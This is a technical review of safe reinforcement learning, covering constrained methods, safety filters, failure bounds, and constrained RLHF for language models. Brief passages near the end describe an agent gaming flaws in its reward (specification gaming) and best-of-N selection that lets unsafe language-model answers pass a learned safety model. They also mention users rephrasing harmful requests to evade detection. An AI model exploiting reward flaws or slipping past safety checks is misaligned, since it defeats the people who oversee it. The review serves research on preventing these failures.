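In the hardware tests, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone ran policies trained entirely in simulation. The tests therefore show that the policies transfer to hardware, but not that a real robot can learn safely with this method.

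In the walking task, the humanoid had to keep its body at least 0.67 metres above the ground, avoid tilting too far and keep its centre of pressure between its feet. RSGF-RL had far fewer violations than PPO, a standard learning method without safety constraints, and eventually earned a similar reward. Unlike PPO, it also kept to height limits while learning to squat and crawl.

In the squatting test, which compared more methods, RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than a multiplier method, with about the same reward. PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended on the task, and there was no clear way to choose it in advance. RSGF-RL doesn't need such a penalty, which may be its main practical advantage.

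The drone had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. In simulation, RSGF-RL earned about as much reward as PPO and kept the violation rate low throughout training. PPO earned its reward at the expense of safety, even with penalties for getting too close to obstacles. The real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

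The paper acknowledges that its experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of episodes and the step size, and that its safety guarantees are loose compared with the results. The cost and gradient estimates were biased, partly because they relied on learned neural networks, and nobody has a tight bound on this bias. In the crawling task, the height limit became stricter during training, which the theorem does not directly cover.

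The test settings make the guarantees even looser. The humanoid tests used α = 0.00002. With that α, β = 1 and a sampling error of 0.05, the bound on the excess is at least 62, even with no bias. For comparison, the largest possible discounted cost in a ten-second episode is about 99.

The tests also relied on the paper's result that a limit on average cost can imply a limit on the probability of a violation. For the humanoid, the target was a violation probability of at most 10%. The result is exact without discounting, but a discount factor of 0.99 gives a violation in the last of 500 steps less than 1% of the weight of one in the first. The 10% limit then becomes about 300%, which does not restrict the probability at all. The paper's correction would make the cost limit about 30 times stricter.

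### Staying close to a policy that is known to be safe

Before training starts, *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) gives operators a bound on the probability of failure. They first run a base policy many times. If 10,000 runs end without a violation, they can be 99.9% confident that the policy's probability of failure is at most 0.07% per run.

The new policy may be at most α times as likely as the base policy to take any action. Over an episode of T steps, any unsafe sequence of events is therefore at most αᵀ times as likely, so the failure probability is at most 0.07% × αᵀ. This bound requires no model of the environment and no accurate cost estimates. At each step, SPoRt replaces the learner's policy with the closest one that stays within the α limit, so the bound also holds during training.

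The bound becomes useless in long episodes. With α = 1.05, it is about 9% after 100 steps and more than 100% after 150. To keep it at 1% over a 500-step humanoid episode, no action could become more than about 0.5% more likely than under the base policy, which leaves little room to learn. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the bound suits tasks with short episodes, and their experiments show a trade-off between a tight bound and task performance.

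The table compares the methods in this section.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRABS | No unsafe steps | A safe starting policy, an accurate range of models and a correct barrier function | No violations on tasks with two to four state variables |
| SAILR | A bound on the probability of failure | A backup policy and good risk estimates | Far fewer violations than standard methods |
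| SOOPER | Average limit in every episode, with high probability, but the proof has a gap | A safe prior policy and smooth dynamics with known bounds | Average cost within the limit in five simulated tasks and on a real car |
| ProSh | A bound on expected cost that depends on the critic's error | An accurate cost critic | Far fewer violations of the cost limit, even early on |
| ActSafe | Average limit in every episode, with high probability | Safe starting policies and an accurate range of models | Slower to learn a pendulum task than SBSRL |
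| SBSRL | Average limit in every episode, with high probability | Safe starting policies, smooth dynamics and enough sampled models | Average cost within the limit in two simulated tasks and on a real car |
| RSGF-RL | A bound on the excess over the limit, with high probability | Small steps, a known bound on bias and up to billions of episodes per update | Fewer violations than PPO in simulation, with no training on real robots |
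| SPoRt | A bound on the probability of failure in each episode | A tested base policy and short episodes | Better task performance when the bound was looser |

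## What fewer violations cost in reward and learning time

SPoRt's policies performed better when their safety bound was looser, and OptPess-LP can spend millions of episodes running a policy that the operators already had. Oh and colleagues argue that stricter safety need not slow or weaken learning. They prove that an agent trained behind a suitable safety filter eventually earns as much as the best safe policy. Zuo and Stradi prove that any learner that meets an average-cost limit in every episode must lose a certain amount of reward. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the reward an agent earns after learning, while the second concerns the reward it loses during learning.

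Making a warehouse robot safer can have four drawbacks. The robot may make fewer deliveries while it trains, which is regret. It may need more episodes to learn a good policy and more computing time to choose or check each action. It may also never try a better way of working that would have been safe, and the resulting loss can continue long after training ends.

### The regret that every cautious learner must accept

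Zuo and Stradi study the same situation as OptPess-LP and S-OPS, where the agent starts with a known policy of margin d and must meet the limit in every episode. They prove that in the worst case the regret is at least of order

√K/ρ + 1/(dρ)

where ρ is the best margin of any policy. Their own algorithm, MA-OPS, matches this dependence on K, d and ρ up to logarithms.

With K = 10,000, ρ = 0.5 and d = 0.01, the two terms are 200 each and total 400, ignoring constants and logarithms. The leading term for the earlier algorithms, √K/d, is 10,000. If an episode can earn at most 1, a robot cannot lose more than 10,000 over 10,000 episodes anyway, so the older bound guarantees nothing here.

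The √K/ρ term comes from dangers that are too small to detect. Suppose each episode is a single choice among three routes, and the limit is 0.5 scrapes per run. The known route averages 0.49 scrapes, so d is 0.01, and the careful route averages 0.375, so ρ is 0.125. Both deliver half a parcel on average, while the fast route delivers one. The fast route averages either 0.5 scrapes, which meets the limit, or 0.50125, which exceeds it. After 10,000 runs, the robot's estimate of this average is still off by about 0.005, four times the difference between the two possibilities.

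If the true figure is 0.50125, the robot has to take the careful route at least 1% of the time to stay within the limit. Since it can't rule this out, it must do the same when the true figure is 0.5 and the caution is unnecessary. It then loses about 50 parcels over 10,000 episodes. In general, the robot cannot detect an excess of order 1/√K over K episodes, so it must take the careful route for a share of about that excess divided by ρ. The total loss is of order √K/ρ.

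The 1/(dρ) term comes from starting with a weak policy. Suppose a robot delivers nothing on its known route and one parcel on either of two new routes. One new route averages 0.375 scrapes and the other 0.75, but the robot doesn't know which is which. A policy that stays within the limit whichever route is worse can take the new routes in at most 14% of episodes in total. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ρ², or 64, tries, and the robot can make only on the order of d/ρ tries per episode. The search therefore takes on the order of 1/(dρ), or 800, episodes, and the robot delivers nothing in most of them.

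These calculations give the right growth rates, but the minimum loss guaranteed by the proof is much smaller. The proof's constant for the 1/(dρ) term is 1/1,152, which amounts to less than one parcel in this example. The theorem also requires ρ to be at most 1/8, so the figure of 400 above describes MA-OPS's upper bound, not a proven minimum. The hard cases in the proof have fixed rewards, so the loss can occur even when rewards don't change between episodes.

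Operators can reduce the 1/(dρ) term without finding a better policy than the one they already have. Since d depends on an upper bound on the existing policy's cost, d may be small only because they have tested that policy too little. If they can show that a policy they had rated at 0.49 scrapes averages at most 0.45, d rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and the term falls to a fifth of its previous value.

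### How MA-OPS searches for a larger margin

During its search, MA-OPS repeats four operations:

1. It finds the policy that would have the largest margin if costs and transitions were as favourable as the data allow. With high probability, this optimistic margin is at least ρ.
2. If d is at least half the optimistic margin, it keeps the starting policy and ends the search.
3. Otherwise, it estimates the new policy's margin pessimistically, using the highest plausible costs and the least favourable transitions. If this is at least half the optimistic margin, the new policy replaces the starting one and the search ends.
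4. If neither test succeeds, it mixes the two policies with S-OPS's rule and runs the mixture until the new policy has had one episode. It then updates its estimates and starts again.

Whichever test ends the search, the agent has a policy with a known margin of at least ρ/2. It then runs S-OPS with that policy for the remaining episodes.

Suppose the limit is an average of 0.6 scrapes per episode, the known route averages at most 0.59, and a better route averages 0.1. At first the robot must allow for an untried route averaging 1 scrape, so it can try that route in only 1 of every 41 episodes. Once it has a known policy that averages at most 0.35, it can try an equally uncertain route in 38% of episodes. The starting margin of 0.01 therefore restricts the robot only while it searches for a better route.

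The search needs about 1/ρ² runs of new policies. Each one requires, on average, e/d runs of the starting policy, where e is how far the new policy exceeds the limit under the pessimistic estimate. In the example, this is 0.4/0.01 = 40 runs. The excess e shrinks as the estimates improve, and its sum over the search is of order 1/ρ, so the total number of runs of the starting policy is of order 1/(dρ).

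Like the other bounds of this kind, MA-OPS's guarantee becomes useful only after very long training. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ρ = 0.5 and d = 0.01, its regret bound falls below the largest possible loss after about 8 billion episodes, compared with about 41 billion for S-OPS. Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors. Zuo and Stradi report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how the two algorithms compare over a few thousand episodes.

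Some algorithms have regret that comes partly from their design rather than from safety itself. For example, Zuo and colleagues prove regret of order K^(5/6) for FlexDOME.

### How many more episodes a strict final policy needs

Operators who train in a simulator may care only about the policy they get at the end. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* compares two goals for that policy. Under relaxed feasibility, its reward may fall short of the best safe policy by at most ε, and its cost may exceed the limit by at most ε. Under strict feasibility, the same shortfall is acceptable but the cost may not exceed the limit at all. The algorithm needs, up to logarithms,

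- SAH³/ε² episodes for the relaxed goal
- SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes for the strict one

For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the bounds come to 160,000 episodes if small violations are allowed and 64 million if none are, which is 400 times as many. The smaller figure matches the best possible for learning with no limit, so in the worst case a limit that allows small violations adds essentially no episodes.

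The factor of 400 arises because the agent has to aim below the limit by a margin Δ to be sure of meeting it. Lowering the best policy's cost by Δ means mixing in the safest policy with a weight of about Δ/ρ, which can reduce reward by up to H × Δ/ρ. To keep this loss below ε, the agent must keep Δ at or below ερ/H and estimate costs that precisely. The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which gives (H/ρ)², or 400.

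This comparison concerns only the final policy. The training policies may break the limit under both goals, so strict feasibility is a weaker guarantee than MA-OPS's. Whether an excess of ε is tolerable also depends on the limit. If the limit is 0.1 collisions, an excess of 0.5 would make it meaningless, so the operators would have to choose a much smaller ε.

### Learning behind a perfect filter

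Oh and colleagues compare two problems. The safety-critical problem is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those with no chance of failure. The filtered problem has no constraint. The agent may propose any action, and a safety filter between the agent and the environment is treated as part of the environment.

The theorem requires a perfect filter. Such a filter replaces every action that could lead out of the largest possible safe set and leaves every other action unchanged. Training must start inside the safe set, rewards must be bounded, and the rules of the environment and the filter must not change. Oh and colleagues then prove three claims:

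- The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges in ordinary problems of this type also converges in the filtered problem.
- A policy whose reward is within ε of the best in the filtered problem is, when run through the same filter, safe and within ε of the best safe policy.

The proof of the third claim compares the choices in each state. When the cart is at speed 4 with 10 cells left before the wall, holding speed and braking are safe but speeding up is not. Suppose the best total reward from there is 7 after holding and 5 after braking, and the filter replaces speeding up with braking. A planner restricted to safe actions chooses between 7 and 5, and the filtered agent chooses among 7, 5 and 5, so both get 7.

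The same holds in every state, so Oh and colleagues show that the two problems have the same Bellman equation. This equation expresses the best reward from each state in terms of the best rewards from the states that can follow. With discounting, it has only one solution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both problems.

The second claim assumes that the learning algorithm's usual requirements, such as trying every relevant action often enough, still hold with the filter in place. Convergence proofs of this kind generally don't cover neural networks like those the paper uses, so its experiments have to show whether learning works with them.

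### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues used a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks. In the *Goal* task, the car drives to a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the *Circle* task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. Each method was trained five times on each task, for 100,000 steps per run on *Goal* and 150,000 on *Circle*.

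The experiments compared two filters. The predictive filter simulates up to 100 steps with a learned backup policy and checks that the car can stop safely. The other filter needs less computation and relies on a neural network's estimate of whether the state is safe. The baselines were CPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method without a cost limit. A violation ended the episode for SAC, so it lost all future reward.

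The simulating filter had no violations in any run, over a total of 1.25 million steps. The neural filter had some, but fewer than either comparison method. On *Goal*, the two filtered agents earned about the same final reward, while CPO earned much less in the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. On *Circle*, the agent with the simulating filter learned much faster than the others and earned the most. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered agent crashes often when it chases speed near the wall, and that the filter prevents these wasted attempts. On *Goal*, the direct path is often clear anyway, and the gain was smaller.

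These results show that a filter can speed up learning, but they leave out the computation the filter needs. Oh and colleagues trained the backup policy for two million steps in the simulator, 20 times the training budget on *Goal* and 13 times the budget on *Circle*. The violation counts start only after that training. The simulating filter may also need up to 10 million simulated steps to check one *Goal* run. Since a filter is reusable, the extra computation makes more sense for a fleet of robots with many jobs than for one robot with a single job.

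Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense, because the neural one makes mistakes and the simulation-based one, like any predictive filter, is only as permissive as its backup policy allows. The experiments therefore support the idea that filtered learning works well, but they don't test the claim that filtering loses nothing.

### Why the two results are compatible

The perfect filter already contains the knowledge that Zuo and Stradi's learner has to acquire. Building one for the robot with two new routes would require knowing which route averages 0.75 scrapes. A robot with that knowledge could take the better route from the first episode, without the 800-episode search. The lower bound includes the episodes the agent needs to learn the constraint, while in Oh and colleagues' setting the designers have done that work before training starts.

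The results also concern different stages of training. Oh and colleagues' theorem describes the reward that the agent approaches in the limit, but doesn't bound how long this takes. The average regret of MA-OPS per episode also becomes negligible in the limit. In the example with ρ = 0.5 and d = 0.01, it is about 0.04 after 10,000 episodes and 0.0022 after a million. So neither result implies that a safe learner must end up worse than the best safe policy.

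Zuo and Stradi's theorem also does not cover a requirement of zero failures. No policy can have fewer than zero failures, so the margin ρ is zero and the bound is infinite.

### When several proposals lead to one action

A filter can make learning harder even when it allows every safe action. When a filter replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one, many proposed actions lead to the same executed action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing.

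A safety filter can remove the signal a learner needs to improve. This is easiest to see in learners with two neural networks, a critic that estimates the long-term reward of each action and an actor that shifts towards actions with higher estimates. Suppose the filter limits a robot to 1.4 metres per second in a narrow aisle, where the best speed is 1.0. The robot drives at 1.4 whether the actor proposes 1.9 or 2.0, so an accurate critic rates both proposals the same. The estimates then give the actor no direction in which to shift, and it may keep proposing about 2.0 even though the filter would allow 1.0.

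Designers can place the filter in the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or build it into the policy and compute how changes in the proposal affect the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same either way. Building the filter into the policy still doesn't remove the aliasing. Changing the proposal from 2.0 to 1.9 doesn't change the executed action, so the computed slope is zero. When the filter is in the environment, errors in the critic can accidentally give the actor a useful slope.

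The usual fix is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. With a weight of 0.5, a proposal of 2.0 is penalized by 0.18 and one of 1.6 by 0.02, so training again pushes the actor toward lower speeds. For a filter inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates future penalties. An older method adds the distance directly to the policy's training objective, but this can only move the proposal to the edge of the safe actions (1.4 in the example), not to 1.0.

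They tested these options on four simulated tasks using the TD3 algorithm. The table gives the average reward over seven training runs per setting, and values closer to zero are better. For the repaired versions, it shows only the result for the best of four penalty weights, which favours them somewhat.

| Task | Filter in the environment | With a penalty | Filter in the policy | With the better repair |
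|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Stabilising a drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Steering past obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Running a building's battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

A filter in the policy did worse on three of the four tasks without repairs, but did best on three with them. The penalty for a filter in the environment helped clearly only on the drone task, where it also reduced the filter's interventions from 194 to 46 per test. Because a penalty changes the agent's objective, a strong one teaches the agent to stay too far from an obstacle when the best safe path runs close to it. On the obstacle task, a penalty weight of 2 lowered the reward from −34.2 to −48.1.

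A2C, a different learner, failed the pendulum task almost completely without a repair, with an average reward of −177. A weight of 0.5 improved the average to −25, but a weight of 2 gave only −156. Results varied widely between runs throughout, so small differences mean little.

The better repairs also took more computing time. Putting the filter in the policy made training take 3.6 to 12.5 times as long, because the computer had to calculate the filter's gradient as well as its output.

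Adding a filter only after training avoids these problems during training but creates others. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports that developing the controller separately from the filter often degrades performance. In experiments in simulation and on a small real drone, controllers trained with the filter learned to account for it. Removing a filter after training can also hurt performance. In *CBF-RL* (2025), policies trained with only a filter learned quickly and safely but did markedly worse once it was removed. Policies that also received a reward for safe behaviour could reach the goal without the filter.

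### Good behaviour that is never tried

Real filters are usually stricter than perfect ones, because designers work with approximate models and leave room for error. The argument behind Oh and colleagues' theorem still applies, but the agent approaches the best policy the filter allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

The reward lost to an overly cautious filter doesn't shrink with experience. Suppose the robot could safely drive at 2 metres per second in the main aisle, but the filter allows only 1.4. If it spends all its time driving, it delivers 14 parcels per episode instead of 20, a loss of 60,000 parcels over 10,000 episodes. Its regret could still be close to zero when measured against the best policy that the filter allows. Similarly, regret for methods that expand outwards from a known safe region can leave out the reward available in safe areas they cannot reach.

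MA-OPS avoids this loss because its regret is measured against every policy within the average limit, and it may occasionally try risky policies. Its weaker safety guarantee allows it to send a robot down a bad route in one run out of 41, which a filter that rules out all failures would not permit.

### What would settle the rest of the dispute

The main missing theorem is a regret bound for an agent that learns with a safety filter while the filter improves from data. The bound would have to include the regret from learning the constraint, which Oh and colleagues' theorem leaves out, and the lasting regret from a filter that is too strict. Oh and colleagues also leave open how fast learning converges, even with a fixed, perfect filter.

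An experiment on a problem as small as the cart, with about 1,000 states, could answer much of the practical question sooner, because researchers can compute both the perfect filter and the best safe policy. They could then compare filters that are stricter than necessary by known amounts with each other, with an unfiltered learner, and with MA-OPS under an average limit. The comparison would need to count every training step and every violation, including those from building the filter. If the filtered agents still learned faster with those steps counted, the gain on the *Circle* task would not be due only to the two million steps that came before it.

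## How guarantees fail when their assumptions are wrong

The failure probability δ accounts for chance but not for false assumptions. Operators have to get the assumptions right before training starts, because a robot can cause damage before they discover an error. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that safety should therefore rest only on assumptions users can interpret and judge reliable. The table applies this test to the main assumptions from the preceding sections.

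| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | What operators can check before training |
|---|---|---|
| Danger changes no faster than a known rate | SafeOpt, SafeMDP, CoLSafe-MDP | Physics, simulations or similar terrain, but not the unexplored area itself |
| The agent's uncertainty estimates are wide enough | SafeOpt, SOOPER, SBSRL | Accuracy on recorded data, but not in states nobody has visited |
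| The starting or backup policy is as safe as believed | OptPess-LP, S-OPS, SOOPER | Its average cost, by running it many times |
| The cost signal records the harm | All methods with a learned or hand-written cost | Known kinds of accident only |
| The environment stays the same | Most methods | Past changes, but not future ones |
| Someone or something can reset the agent | Methods that learn in episodes | Usually whether a reset is possible, but not every accident that would prevent one |

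### Danger that grows faster than expected

SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP depend on a correct value for L, the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. In the yard, where L was 2 per metre, a lower bound of 1.0 certified cells up to half a metre away. A cell 0.4 m away passes, because 1.0 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. If the true rate is 4 per metre, that cell's value could be as low as 1.0 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.6, and the robot could tip over. Only the ground within 0.25 m is certain to be safe, which is a quarter of the certified area. Measuring the same spot again doesn't help, because the error is in L.

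CoLSafe-MDP uses the Lipschitz constant L twice, once to allow for measurements taken in neighbouring cells and once to extend its estimate to a new cell, so an L that is too small introduces error both times. In the 20 by 20 grid, L was 0.08 and the bandwidth was one cell. If the true constant were 0.16, each use would understate the danger by 0.08, and a cell that only just passes could lie 0.16 below the threshold.

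Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L from data, as Murali and colleagues suggest, requires measurements of the unknown function, which must themselves be safe to take. If the robot finds that the value changes by 0.4 over 0.2 m, then, ignoring noise, L is at least 2. It could be higher, because the value may change faster beyond the next kerb. Operators can still estimate L from data recorded on similar ground, but the guarantee then depends on how similar the ground is.

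Choosing a larger L would be more cautious, but the robot would get stuck more often on ground that is only just safe. With L = 4 and cells 0.4 m apart, it cannot certify the next cell until the lower bound at its current cell reaches 1.6.

### Confidence intervals narrower than the proof requires

SafeOpt's confidence intervals form a band that must contain the true safety function everywhere. Fiedler and colleagues write β for the number of standard deviations on each side of the estimate, and the proof requires

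β = B + a term for measurement noise

where B is an upper bound on the function's norm, a measure of how irregular it is. For a function with a norm of 10, β must therefore be above 10. Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt and its variants used rules of thumb, such as a β of 2, 3 or 4. As with RSGF-RL, whose tests used far fewer episodes than its theorem demands, the theorem then doesn't cover the algorithm that people run.

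To see whether this matters, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the function left the band somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, though the number varied greatly between functions. They then ran several versions of the algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, for 20 rounds per run, and set δ to 1% in the versions with a proved bound.

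| Version | Runs with an unsafe choice, average | Runs with an unsafe choice, worst function | Runs that could not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proved bound, norm set too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proved bound, true norm (10) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proved bound, norm set too high (20) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
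| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The promised 1% limit applies to each function separately, so the 0.86% average in the second row doesn't show that the guarantee held. An operator whose machine resembled the worst function would see an unsafe choice in about one run in seven.

The theorem held, with no unsafe choices when the norm was correct. But nobody knows how to find the norm of a real machine's safety function. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for it and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Overestimating the norm isn't a good solution either, since doubling it stopped two thirds of the runs from starting. SOOPER and SBSRL have a similar difficulty, because their theorems assume a known bound on how irregular the robot's dynamics are.

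Fiedler and colleagues address this problem with LoSBO, which replaces the band with two simpler quantities, L and the largest possible measurement error E. It certifies an option at distance x from a measurement y if y − E − L × x is at least the threshold. In the yard, a reading of 1.3 with E = 0.2 and L = 2 certifies everything within 0.55 m. If L and E are right, certified options are certain to be safe, because the true value at the measured spot is at least y − E and can fall by at most L × x. Designers can then tune β freely because it affects only exploration.

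LoSBO also performed best in the tests, although there is no proof that it explores well, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suspect that it could get stuck in unusual cases. They computed L from each test function and added 10%, so the tests only show how LoSBO behaves when L is right. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, they suggest taking L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and accept that practitioners have to judge this case by case.

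### When a more accurate prior is less safe

An agent can also start from a rough belief about what its actions do and correct it with experience. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the quality of that belief matters. The agent sees which cells within two steps are unsafe and estimates the probability that each action leads into one of them. It adds an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent revisits a state, and rules out actions whose risk exceeds a cap. If every action exceeds the cap, it takes the one that looks least risky.

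The agents had to cross a slippery bridge like the one in the tests of probabilistic shielding, where 4% of moves went in a random wrong direction. Each agent's initial belief is equivalent to having seen each of the four unintended outcomes once and the intended move a set number of times. That number is 1 for the uninformed agent, 12 for the weakly informed agent, and 96 for the accurately informed agent, which matches the true probabilities. The table gives averages over ten agents.

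| Initial belief | Risk cap | Episodes | Episodes that ended in an unsafe cell | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
| Uninformed | 33% | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |
| Ordinary learner with a penalty | None | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |

The accurately informed agent entered unsafe cells far more often than the weakly informed one. It correctly estimated a 1% chance of slipping into an adjacent unsafe cell, which the cap allowed, so it walked next to the danger. The weakly informed agent overestimated that chance at 6.25%, so it stayed one cell further away. Its safety advantage disappeared when Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves. It then failed 14.5 times, about as often as the accurately informed agent, and crossed the bridge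 only 17.6 times in 500 episodes.

Tightening the cap helped the accurate agent without reducing its crossings, but it hurt the uninformed one, whose failure rate was 28% under the strict cap and 11% under the loose one. Because the uninformed agent had no useful belief, every action near the danger looked too risky to it, so it picked one at random and kept repeating it if nothing bad happened. In one run it stood still near the unsafe cells until it slipped. A conservative margin thus needs a model that can at least tell which actions are safer.

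### A backup that takes over too late

Operators can test a starting policy by running it, which makes its margin one of the easier assumptions to check, but an error can still push the cost over the limit. In the earlier S-OPS example, the limit was 10, the known policy cost 6 and the pessimistic estimate for the new policy was 14, so the agent ran each policy half the time. If the known policy really costs 9, the mixture can cost up to 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 14 = 11.5. With costs between 0 and 20 per episode, about 920 test runs are enough to establish with 99% confidence that the true average is at most 1 above the measured one, as long as conditions during training match those of the test.

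A backup policy is harder to test because it has to recover from whatever situation the learner gets into. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) studied this in simulation with a drone and a cart that balances a pole. They first trained a safety policy for 2 to 2.5 million steps from all kinds of starting states. A second policy then learned to reach goals, and the safety policy took over whenever its neural networks predicted that, in the worst 10% of cases, returning to a stable state would take too long or pass too close to failure.

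The cart made at most 27 mistakes in any run of 500,000 steps, and the drone made at most 7 in any run of a million steps. Some runs had no mistakes. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a learner that ignored safety, partly because some goals were close to the edge of the track.

The number of mistakes depended heavily on the safety policy. Of the four that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained for the cart, one led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in a run. All of the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken control, so the switch came too late. In a typical failure, the networks disagreed strongly just beforehand, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in such states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using this disagreement as a warning and continuing to train the safety policy during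 exploration.

Switching earlier, by using stricter thresholds, also prevented mistakes in every run with the cart, but the cart reached few of its goals. The best settings differed between the two machines, and finding them by trial and error will cause accidents. The study offers no theorem, on the grounds that one would need strong assumptions about the environment and a nearly perfect safety policy.

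It also rejects MASE's assumption that an agent can stop safely at any moment, since doing nothing leads to a mistake for both the cart and the drone. This safety policy learned in a simulator, where resets are harmless. On real hardware, an irreversible crash ends the sequence of episodes that the theorems assume.

### A cost signal that misses the harm

Suppose the warehouse robot's bumper registers only hard impacts. Brushing past people then adds nothing to the measured cost, so a robot rewarded for speed will learn to do it. Every theorem about the robot's expected cost can still hold, because the theorems are about the cost measured by the bumper.

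Designers can add a cost for an unwanted behaviour, but only after they have seen it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) did this for a simulated cleaning task in which the agent exploited flaws in its reward. A cost aimed at the discovered exploits removed them from the final policy and recovered much of the intended performance.

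Errors that are rare on average can become common when an algorithm searches for high reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a language model that writes N answers, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. Suppose 1% of its answers are unsafe, pass the safety model and score higher than any safe answer. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for N = 100 and over 99% for N = 500. This happens even if the safety model's average error is tiny, provided unsafe answers dominate among the highest scores.

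Limiting how far the selection may depart from the model's ordinary answers caps the effect at a level that doesn't depend on N. But if 1% of the accepted answers are unsafe, a moderate limit still allows that share to rise to about 11%, and no limit of this kind can bring it below the 1% that the safety model let through. Wachi and colleagues study selection after training, but maximising reward under a learned cost during training also favours the same kind of error. A test of the cost model's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the cost limit will hold.

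### Data from an environment that no longer exists

Most of the guarantees assume that the environment stays the same after the data are collected. Suppose a robot has driven a route 10,000 times with an average of 0.05 collisions per run, under a limit of 0.1. The operators then move a workbench next to the route, and the true average rises to 0.5. If the robot averages all its data with no allowance for uncertainty, its estimate reaches the limit only after 1,250 more runs and about 625 more collisions.

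Using only the last 1,000 runs shortens this to about 112 runs and 56 collisions. However, it makes the estimate less precise in normal times, raising the uncertainty from 0.01 to roughly 0.03, so the robot is more cautious than it needs to be. WC-OPS reduces this loss of precision by favouring recent data only after violations mount, though its guarantees weaken when costs change. If a single accident is irreversible, any method that detects change through the harm it causes will respond too late.

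### How far this has reached language models

Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023) brought constrained training to language models. It learns a reward from human judgements of helpfulness and a cost from judgements of harmfulness, then maximises reward while limiting expected cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this as a relaxation of a limit on each answer's cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit on expected cost but tests the trained model on held-out prompts. If the test cannot confirm with probability 1 − δ that the model meets the limit, the method returns no model, and developers can keep the old one. In 30 trials with δ = 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model, but every candidate passed the test, so the trials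 did not test the fallback. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs relative to a reference model, not only the average. Its version focused on the worst answers gave 97% safe answers, against 93% for Safe RLHF, according to the same cost model that trained both. When a separate model compared the two on unfamiliar harmful prompts, the new version won 29% of comparisons and lost 25%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

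Resets are easy here because each prompt starts afresh, and none of these three methods requires a known rate of change in danger between neighbouring states. Unlike the method by Chen and colleagues, they don't guarantee a limit on expected harm during training. The assumption about the cost signal still applies in full, because all these limits are on a learned estimate of harm. The assumption of an unchanging environment also still applies. The held-out test covers only prompts like those in the test set, and Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues warn that harmful requests that were rare in training may become common, or users may rephrase them to avoid detection.
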